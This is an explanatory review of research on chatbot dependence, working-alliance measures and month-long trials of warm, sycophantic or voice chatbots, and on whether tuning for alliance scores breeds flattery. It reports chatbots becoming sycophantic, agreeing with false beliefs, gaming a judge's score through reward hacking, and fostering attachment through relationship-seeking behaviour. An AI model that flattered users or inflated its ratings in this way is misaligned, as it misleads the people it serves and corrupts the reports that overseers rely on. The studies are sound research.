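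Usage time is some evidence of dependence. Scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, rise with it. But it can miss dependence, because someone who cannot send an email without a chatbot's approval may use it for only ten minutes a day, and someone who has reached the limit on one chatbot may continue on another. On the other hand, heavy use in the first weeks of a course of exercises may just mean that the user is doing them.

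### Measures to run beside the WAI

A few additional measures can cover what the alliance score leaves out. A team should collect them before the first conversation if possible, then every four weeks, and once more after access ends.

- **Separation distress.** Ask how upset the user was, from 0 to 10, the last time they could not use the chatbot. A real interruption is better than an imagined one, so a team could ask after an outage or arrange a two-day break, with human support available and no break for anyone at risk. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a gentler version, asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended.
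- **Failed attempts to cut down.** Ask whether the user wanted to use the chatbot less, whether they tried, and whether they managed it. Without the question about wanting to, a contented user and one who has given up trying would look the same. The study in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* included failed attempts in its measure of problematic use and measured emotional attachment separately, which is the right approach.
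- **Time with other people.** Ask how many evenings in the past week the user spent with friends or family, and whom they turned to when they last felt upset. The baseline is essential here, because a lonely person who starts using a chatbot will have a low score from the beginning.
- **Use after the goal is met.** Record the user's goal in their own words, ask regularly whether they have reached it, and compare use in the four weeks before and after. Also ask about new goals, since a user who has moved on to another problem has a good reason to continue. A companion's user with no goal should skip this measure.
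- **Logged use.** Check the session log for total time and late-night use, and ask about other chatbots. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students behaved in companionship-style ways in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of that gap depends on how broadly the researchers defined companionship, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' own descriptions.

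These answers are best kept separate, because in a total a busy social life could cancel out three failed attempts to stop. No validated cutoffs exist for this combination, so the team should decide in advance which answers will prompt it to contact a user, such as a failed attempt to cut down together with a clear fall in time spent with others.

### Two users with the same alliance score

Suppose Anna and Mark both want to drive on motorways again after an accident, and use the same chatbot to plan the steps. In week 6, each scores 4.00 for goal, 4.25 for task and 4.75 for bond.

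| Measure | Anna | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average WAI-SR score, week 6 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Logged use, week 6 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Distress during a two-day break (0 to 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Attempts to cut down, past four weeks | None, and no wish to | Three, all failed |
| Evenings with other people, before starting and in week 6 | 3, then 4 | 3, then 1 |
| Goal met | Week 8 | Week 8 |
| Logged use, week 12 | 20 minutes | 7 hours |

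Neither the alliance scores nor the hours distinguish Anna and Mark in week 6. Mark's distress during the break suggests attachment, but it would not be alarming if the rest of his column matched Anna's. His failed attempts to cut down point to dependence, and his lost evenings suggest that the chatbot is replacing other people. The team should ask him about both, since he may have stopped going out for an unrelated reason. If the chatbot is the cause, he needs help reducing his use gradually and finding support elsewhere, because cutting him off abruptly could leave him worse off.

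Anna and Mark both learned to drive on motorways again, so a trial that measured only this outcome would count two successes. If they filled in the WAI-SR again in week 12, Anna's scores might fall because she and the chatbot have nothing left to work on, while Mark's could well rise. A team that looked only at these scores would conclude that the chatbot was now serving Mark better than Anna.

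## What month-long randomised trials found on attachment and wellbeing

Anna and Mark used the same chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether a chatbot with a cooler manner would have left Mark less dependent. Testing that requires randomly assigning people to different chatbots and following them for weeks. Several teams have published such trials since 2025. The trials measured attachment, loneliness and mood, but none appears to have used the WAI.

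*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk (University of Oxford and UK AI Security Institute) and six colleagues, reports the largest trial. The team recruited 2,028 adults to match the UK census on age, gender and ethnicity. For four weeks, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

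The team wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A relationship-seeking AI shows personality and simulated feeling, discloses things about itself, and signals interest in a continuing relationship. The simplest method is to give the model written instructions, but a participant can undo those by asking it to behave differently. When simulated users tried this, relationship-seeking scores dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale.

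So Kirk and colleagues changed the model from the inside. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing its next word. From about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers trained another list of numbers, a steering vector, which pushes the activations towards one kind of reply or the other:

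steered activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, positive values make it warmer and more personal, and negative values make it colder and more formal. Even at stronger settings, the simulated users could shift the model's manner by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or to debate UK policy. For half the participants, the AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the rest it started each day without them.

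The main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, so the differences are probably larger than those between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one. In separate tests, the steering also raised the share of sycophantic answers, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects below may be due to the chatbot's agreement with users rather than its friendliness.

Another 1,506 people from the same pool of volunteers had a single session with one of the five versions and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so only comparisons between versions within the same study are randomised.

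### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually occur together, but someone may keep opening a phone game that stopped being fun weeks ago. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation by asking how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed every Friday with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

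| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 |
| Reliance (wanting to discuss problems, using its advice) | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

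Except for the last row, these are averages over the month, and they hide opposite trends. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Helpfulness hardly changed. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones.

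Participants grew more attached to the AI and sadder about parting from it, while their excitement faded and they felt less understood by it. Perceived understanding fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues therefore reject a comparison with a good marriage, where excitement may also fade as attachment grows, but perceived understanding should deepen.

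The rise in separation distress is less convincing than the difference between versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the statement meant something different. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the last it meant the conversations were over. People could have been equally attached throughout and still given a higher answer at the end. The 6.04-point difference between versions doesn't have this problem, since everyone faced the same ending.

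The researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study treats the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warm versions, at a rate of about 25% compared with 21% for the cold versions, as implied by the published figures. That is roughly one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version are compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one, it is one more for every 11.

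These figures are easy to over-read. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking dipped slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with a serious problem. The last Friday's answers will also have moved some people into the "wanting rose" column. The test behind the one-in-23 figure was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, which is equivalent to the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided test. Because the sessions were scheduled and paid, participants had little reason to try cutting down and fail, which would be a clearer sign of dependence.

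### The goodbye test and the dose curve

Because people may answer questions about sadness carelessly or politely, the team added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the AI for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who didn't, so the test and the questionnaire seem to measure something in common.

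The 44% rate of saying goodbye is hard to interpret alone, because people are polite to machines even after five minutes. In the single-session study, the rate was about 28%, which is half the odds. This difference fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups, and people who have spent a month in a study may feel it deserves a proper ending.

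The goodbye test separated warm versions from cold ones less clearly than FitTrack's sentimental farewell had separated the two Lauras. Goodbyes were most common at λ = 0.5 but also fairly common at λ = −1, and on average there was no clear difference between warm and cold versions. At λ = −1, 15.8% of participants who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, perhaps because some had hoped for a kind reply.

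Most of the other measures also peaked at moderate warmth. The version at λ = 0.5 was the most engaging, produced the most attachment and most increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. The version at λ = 1 had weaker effects on all three. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off by strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience when they come from a machine. The trial tested only five doses, so it can't pinpoint the peak, but it does show that a company could increase users' attachment by making its chatbot less effusive.

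To see where ordinary chatbots fall on this curve, the team had GPT-4.1 rate the relationship-seeking in replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The ratings rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, more than halfway from the default to the peak.

People could tell whether the chatbot had memory, rating its recall at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without, but memory made surprisingly little difference to most other ratings. As in the InteLLA study, feeling remembered depended on more than memory. When the chatbot had no memory, people still rated the warm versions' recall 13 points higher than the cold versions'.

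### A month of warmth brought no gain in wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out all but a very small benefit or harm from warmth over a month.

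Among people who discussed emotional topics, mood after a conversation was about 2.5 percentage points higher with a warm version of the AI than with a cold one, after adjusting for mood beforehand. This difference shrank over the sessions.

The topic of conversation had a small, unexpected effect on emotional health. People who talked about their own lives every day ended the month slightly worse off than people who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session group, the emotional conversations made almost no difference (0.01), while the political ones may have helped (0.09). Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations as a possible missed opportunity. But this interpretation relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which wasn't randomised. The interval they print for the political benefit, 0.08 to 0.25, is also probably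 a misprint, because 0.09 is almost at its lower end.

None of this tests whether a stronger working alliance helps. Perceived understanding combined feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts, which is close to the bond part of the alliance. The trial didn't measure agreement on goals or tasks, and the chatbot had no plan for participants to agree with. The closest measure was the rating of helpfulness, which warmth didn't change. Unlike Therabot, which did reduce depression, the model was not built for therapy, and most participants had not come for help with a problem.

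### ChatGPT by text and by voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large four-week trial. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, which made nine groups. Seven of the eleven authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

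The outcomes were loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5), and problematic use. The differences below compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and they appear to be in points on each scale.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
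| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These effects are small. The largest, −0.11, is about 0.15 standard deviations. Dependence also started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it had little room to fall.

Adjusting for time spent is also a problem. People using the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. If the engaging voice leads people to talk longer, holding time constant removes that part of its effect. Comparing the randomised groups without this adjustment would probably show a smaller advantage for voice.

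The trial also lost 61% of its participants, so the randomised groups may no longer have been comparable. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished and met the inclusion rules, which, among other criteria, excluded anyone who missed three days in a row. Kirk and colleagues kept about 90% of their participants.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across all nine groups. Fang and colleagues did not include a group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

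### Replika and word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a comparison group that used no chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked screenshots to confirm that they did. They analysed the 155 who finished.

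The two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times larger than any in the two bigger trials. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. After one week and again after two, Replika users wanted someone to talk to, company or support more strongly than the other group did (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but this difference had gone by day 21.

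Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, and 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that Replika is no more habit-forming than the games. This is somewhat reassuring, but daily word puzzles are designed to bring people back each morning, and continued use is a weak measure of attachment. Someone like Mark could be among the 14 people who kept talking to Replika without it showing in an average.

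The two researchers also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, who randomly assigned 149 people to use a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations or to carry on as normal. Attachment rose in the chatbot group, but dependency did not.

### Trials published in 2026

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested agreement separately from warmth. The three-week study divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with versions of GPT-4o that either supported the user's view, stayed neutral or challenged it, all with the same instructions on tone. The fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

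Users of the agreeing version felt more understood by it from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social life than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations), although they spent as much time with other people. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the two groups. In a mediation analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the lower satisfaction was associated with how closely the AI matched other people in making users feel understood, though the link may not be causal.

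*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial at the university in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam's users were in a less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers were after writing, but they ended the trial no less lonely than the journal writers. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners but received less. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

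Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, adds that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand, which may have given them a head start, and that a third of them swapped contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* raises another doubt, because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

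The most favourable result comes from Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned half of 486 American students to use the app for six weeks and the other half to a waitlist. By week 6, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster with the app. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change noticeably.

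Three of the six authors work for or advise the company behind Flourish. The p-values for the app's main effects over time lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the dozen outcomes tested. The waitlist group had nothing new to do, so, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge, any engaging activity might have produced the same gains.

### Why the results differ

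| Trial | System and comparison | Length | Sample | Attachment | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1, warm or cold | 4 weeks | 2,028 UK adults | Separation distress 6 points higher out of 100 with warm versions | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT, by voice or text | 4 weeks | 981 US adults who finished | Dependence 0.07 to 0.11 points lower with voice, out of 5 | Loneliness 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with voice, out of 4 |
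| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | 155 adults who finished | 22% continued with Replika, 62% with games | No clear difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o, agreeing or neutral | 3 weeks | 1,364 US adults across four groups | Felt more understood; readier to ask AI for advice | Same emotional wellbeing; lower social satisfaction |
| UBC | Sam, a fellow student or a journal | 2 weeks | 296 students | Few continued with Sam | Loneliness no lower than with a journal |
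| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish or a waitlist | 6 weeks | 486 students | Not a main outcome | More positive feelings; no change in depression |

Much of the disagreement about wellbeing comes from the choice of comparison group. Flourish did better than a waitlist, while Replika did no better than word games and Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Flourish's gains might have been smaller if Cachia and colleagues had given the waitlisted students a daily puzzle. The app's purpose could also matter, because Flourish prompts people to do things with others, while Replika and Sam mainly offered conversation.

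Results also depend on how soon researchers ask about loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study, people were less lonely straight after talking to a chatbot than just before. But loneliness also gradually fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because a daily check-in from researchers feels caring. Brief relief from loneliness is compatible with the steering trial's finding of no change in mood or wellbeing after a month.

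The results on attachment are harder to reconcile. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment to warmer chatbots, while Fang and colleagues found the least dependence with the engaging voice. However, text was in some ways the warmest of the three ChatGPT versions Fang and colleagues tested. Their classifiers labelled 47% of its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people disclosed more about themselves in text. This explains why text might produce the most dependence, but not why the neutral voice, the least empathetic of the three, produced more than the engaging voice.

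Personal topics also had different effects in the two trials, increasing reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 in Kirk and colleagues' trial and slightly reducing dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial. This is probably partly because the trials asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Participants who spent the month debating UK policy had little advice to act on. Fang and colleagues asked about craving and distress, and their comparison group could talk about anything, including personal matters.

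Perceived understanding fell over the weeks in the steering trial but rose in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. This may be because the second trial used a stronger model and measured perceived understanding after every conversation, each of which was about a personal dilemma. Users may also tire of friendliness sooner than they tire of agreement. A chatbot's jokes and stories about itself can become tiresome by the third week, whereas each new dilemma gives it something new to agree with. This last explanation is a guess, because no trial has varied warmth and agreement separately over a month.

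All six trials recruited people willing to use whatever they were assigned, and most participants were fairly well. People who seek out a chatbot for support can differ greatly from them. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Many could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends, and several had drifted into personal conversations without noticing. A chatbot might relieve more loneliness for someone with nobody else to talk to than it did for the UBC students, and it might also be much harder to give up.

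### What heavy use can and cannot show

The most alarming findings about chatbots and loneliness are mostly correlations with heavy use. In the ChatGPT trial, each standard deviation of extra daily time was associated with loneliness 0.03 points higher, socialising 0.05 lower and dependence 0.10 higher at the end of the month. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in week 2 would become lonelier and might well talk to ChatGPT more, even if the talking did no harm. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, which is modest by everyday standards.

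Surveys cover longer periods but have the same difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, and the researchers used a statistical correction for those who left. By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, though the more dependent users were lonelier. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people more or less lonely, and the balance of these effects could differ between teenagers and pensioners.

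The same caution applies to a much-quoted result from the Replika trial. People who saw more humanlike qualities in Replika thought it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. But they didn't score higher on the separate social health scale, so they may simply have been more enthusiastic about Replika.

To test the effects of heavy use directly, researchers could recruit people who already spend an hour or more a day with a companion chatbot and ask a random half to keep to 15 minutes a day for a month, with support for anyone who struggles. If that half became less lonely and saw more of their friends than the other half did, heavy use would be part of the cause of their earlier loneliness and reduced contact with friends. The number of people who tried to keep to the limit and couldn't would also be a far better measure of dependence than how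 sad users feel on a Friday.

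## Using alliance as a training or design target

In the month-long trials, researchers set how warm or agreeable a chatbot was and then measured how people responded. A company could also work in the opposite direction, adjusting its chatbot until users report a stronger alliance. There is a simple argument that this would make the chatbot less honest:

1. The bond statements reward a chatbot for making users feel liked and appreciated.
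2. Tuning a chatbot on a score strengthens whatever raises the score, including things its designers never wanted.
3. Agreement and flattery make users feel liked and appreciated.
4. Tuning a chatbot on its alliance score will therefore make it agree and flatter more.

Training a model to raise its alliance score won't necessarily teach it to flatter users, because honest help can raise the score too. The outcome depends on whether flattery raises the score more easily than good help does, and on whether anything in the training discourages flattery.

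### What the statements reward

None of the four WAI-SR bond statements is about whether the helper agrees with the user. One is about the helper caring even when the helper disapproves, which makes sense only if the helper sometimes disapproves. A piano teacher can like a pupil and still correct their timing. Approval therefore raises WAI-SR scores only to the extent that users take it as a sign of being liked.

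Other questionnaires reward dishonesty more directly. Two of the 17 "working alliance" statements in *Preference Tree Optimization* reward a simulated therapist for sharing its feelings and for letting the client know when it is happy or sad. A model that told clients it was a program with no feelings to share would lose points on both. If answers run from 1 to 5, as the averages suggest, falling from 5 to 1 on both statements would lower the alliance score by 0.47 points, more than the 0.39 points the model gained from its entire training.

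### Training a therapist on its alliance score

The questionnaire in *Preference Tree Optimization* is part of the training as well as the evaluation. The therapist is Llama-2-7B, a small and old model, and it practises motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people work through mixed feelings about change. GPT-3.5 plays clients who smoke or have obesity, and also acts as the judge under separate instructions. Training works as follows:

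1. At each turn, the therapist model drafts several replies.
2. In one version of the method, the program continues the conversation for five more messages after each draft.
3. The judge fills in the alliance questionnaire and a five-question satisfaction questionnaire for each continuation. The program averages the two scores, so alliance makes up half of the result.
4. The program records the highest-scoring reply as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and keeps the pair if their scores are far enough apart.
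5. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred replies and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

After seven rounds with the five-message look-ahead, the average alliance score had risen from 3.39 to 3.78 and satisfaction from 3.52 to 4.19. These gains support the claim that tuning on a score raises it, but they are weak evidence of better counselling, because the judge that picked the preferred replies also graded the final conversations. The researchers acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the job, and report that human assessments agreed only moderately with the judge. They did not test whether the trained therapist had become more flattering or less truthful, so the study doesn't settle the argument either way.

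### Does approval raise the ratings?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

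| Rating after the conversation | Approving version minus disapproving version |
|---|---|
| "I was in the right" (1 to 7) | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's answers (1 to 7) | +0.46 |
| Trust in its moral character (0 to 7) | +0.45 |
| Trust in its ability (0 to 7) | +0.43 |
| Would use it again for similar questions (1 to 7) | +0.61 |

People preferred the version that left them less willing to apologise or change. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, so it was not an extreme case. The researchers did not use an alliance questionnaire, but they measured moral trust by asking whether the AI was considerate and genuine and had goodwill, which is close to what the bond statements cover.

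Cheng and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of flattery over honesty, because the alternative was blanket disapproval, and a good counsellor would offer neither. They didn't include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Another of their experiments varied approval and tone separately. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Approval made them feel more in the right, while a friendly tone had no clear effect on that or on their willingness to make amends. Approval appears to have raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was friendly. The evidence for that contrast is weak, since its confidence interval only just excludes zero. If it holds up, a chatbot that disagrees kindly may lose little trust, and tuning for alliance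 would be less likely to favour flattery.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A developer might try to avoid the problem by training only the chatbot's tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

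Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models' answers call it a hoax, but a warm model's answer might describe coughing as an interesting response.

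The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not made them worse at everything. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that further training of any kind can make a model forget things. They trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, either with the original replies or with warm ones. On the three factual tests both teams used, the warm models did better than the models trained on the original replies in four of nine comparisons, worse in four, and equally well in one. If warmth were the main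 problem, the warm models should have done worse in most comparisons.

The two results are compatible. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, so general forgetting could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth. Their study can't show much about sycophancy, because their models rarely disagreed with users to begin with. The original Llama model resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase sycophancy.

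They also trained models to use a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one when a user was wrong, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. This raised the rate at which Llama resisted users' opinions to 9.6%, but it still agreed more than 90% of the time.

Neither team trained a model on users' ratings. The closest experiment is a preliminary one by Shi and colleagues, who rewarded a small model for empathy. Its empathy scores rose, but it recalled fewer facts and became more likely to contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This is what the argument predicts, but the evidence comes from one training run of one model.

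### Sycophancy without alliance tuning

A chatbot can be sycophantic even without being trained on users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Much of it was present before preference training, the stage that teaches a model which of two replies people prefer. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest later increase came from a stage that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

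These findings weaken the idea that optimising for human preferences is the main source of flattery. They are less reassuring about alliance scores, because ordinary preference training covers coding, facts and many other tasks in which flattery brings little reward, whereas an alliance score always measures the relationship. The findings also mean that developers can't assume a chatbot is honest just because they never trained it on alliance.

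Recent models can be both warm and honest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in simulated conversations of five user messages and five replies. In one scenario, a user worried about a performance review presses the model to help justify manipulating test data. A separate language model scored sycophancy and coldness independently, so a reply could acknowledge the user's fear without being scored as sycophantic.

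With ordinary instructions, the models gave in to users or flattered them in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. About 94% of these failures came after the first reply, so tests with a single question would have missed most of them. Instructions to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%, but they also made the models colder. Gemini ignored or misdescribed what users had shared in 42% of the scenarios designed to test for this, up from 5.5%.

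Under a third set of instructions, which called for both firmness and proportionate warmth, GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate was 8% and Gemini's was 25%, and neither model became colder than before. The researchers adjusted these instructions by hand to suit their scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the results show that warmth need not come at the expense of honesty, since a model that is sycophantic by default can become much less so without losing its warmth.

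No study seems to have tuned a chatbot on real users' WAI-SR answers and then tested its honesty. A team could do this by training separate copies of one model on the bond score, the goal and task scores, and the total score, then testing each copy in conversations like those in *FIGS*. If the argument is right, the copy trained on the bond score should give in most often.

### Why the total hides the conflict

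Suppose a flattering agent and a challenging agent receive these average scores:

| Agent | Bond | Task | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Challenging | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A developer who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either agent. The flattering agent scores a full point higher on bond, while the challenging agent averages half a point higher on task and goal. A few more compliments might add 0.3 points to the flattering agent's bond score, which would raise its total to 3.7. The challenging agent could gain the same amount on task, but only if its users became clearer about how to change.

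This example supports a common reply to the argument from optimisation, that empty agreement can lower scores on the goal and task statements. Someone who has heard only praise should find it hard to say that they have new ways of looking at their problem. But this protection is incomplete. Brünahl and colleagues object that a chatbot can get users to report agreement on goals by mirroring the users' own. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval raised trust in the AI's ability, and that participants often described the approving AI as objective or fair. Such users might well say that they and the chatbot are working on the problem in the right way.

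Another reply is that human therapists challenge their clients and still have strong alliances. Brünahl and colleagues point out that an established bond helps a client tolerate the disagreement. Whether tuning would allow such challenges depends on when users give their ratings. Suppose an agreeable chatbot scores 4.0 in each of three sessions. Another scores 4.0 in the first session, falls to 3.2 in the second after challenging the user, and reaches 4.4 in the third after repairing the strain. The second chatbot ends with the stronger alliance, but its average is 3.87. Training on the average would discourage the challenge, while training on the last score would encourage it.

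A chatbot also seems able to score highly on alliance while being honest that it is a machine. Woebot presented itself as a robot, and its users reported strong bonds with it, although the study had no control group. But nobody had tuned Woebot's script on those scores, and a chatbot that is open about being a machine can still be wrong about other things.

### Can an honest chatbot leave users less free?

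A chatbot could tell the truth about every subject and still make itself hard to leave or steer users away from other people. User autonomy therefore needs to be tested separately from truthfulness, including whether users know what the chatbot is, can choose how warm it is, can stop using it, and hear about people who could help.

Telling users they are talking to an AI is necessary, but it does little to protect their judgement. In their remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger among those who saw the adviser as more objective. It may therefore be more useful to tell users that the chatbot may agree too readily and, if true, that the company trained it partly on how much people liked it.

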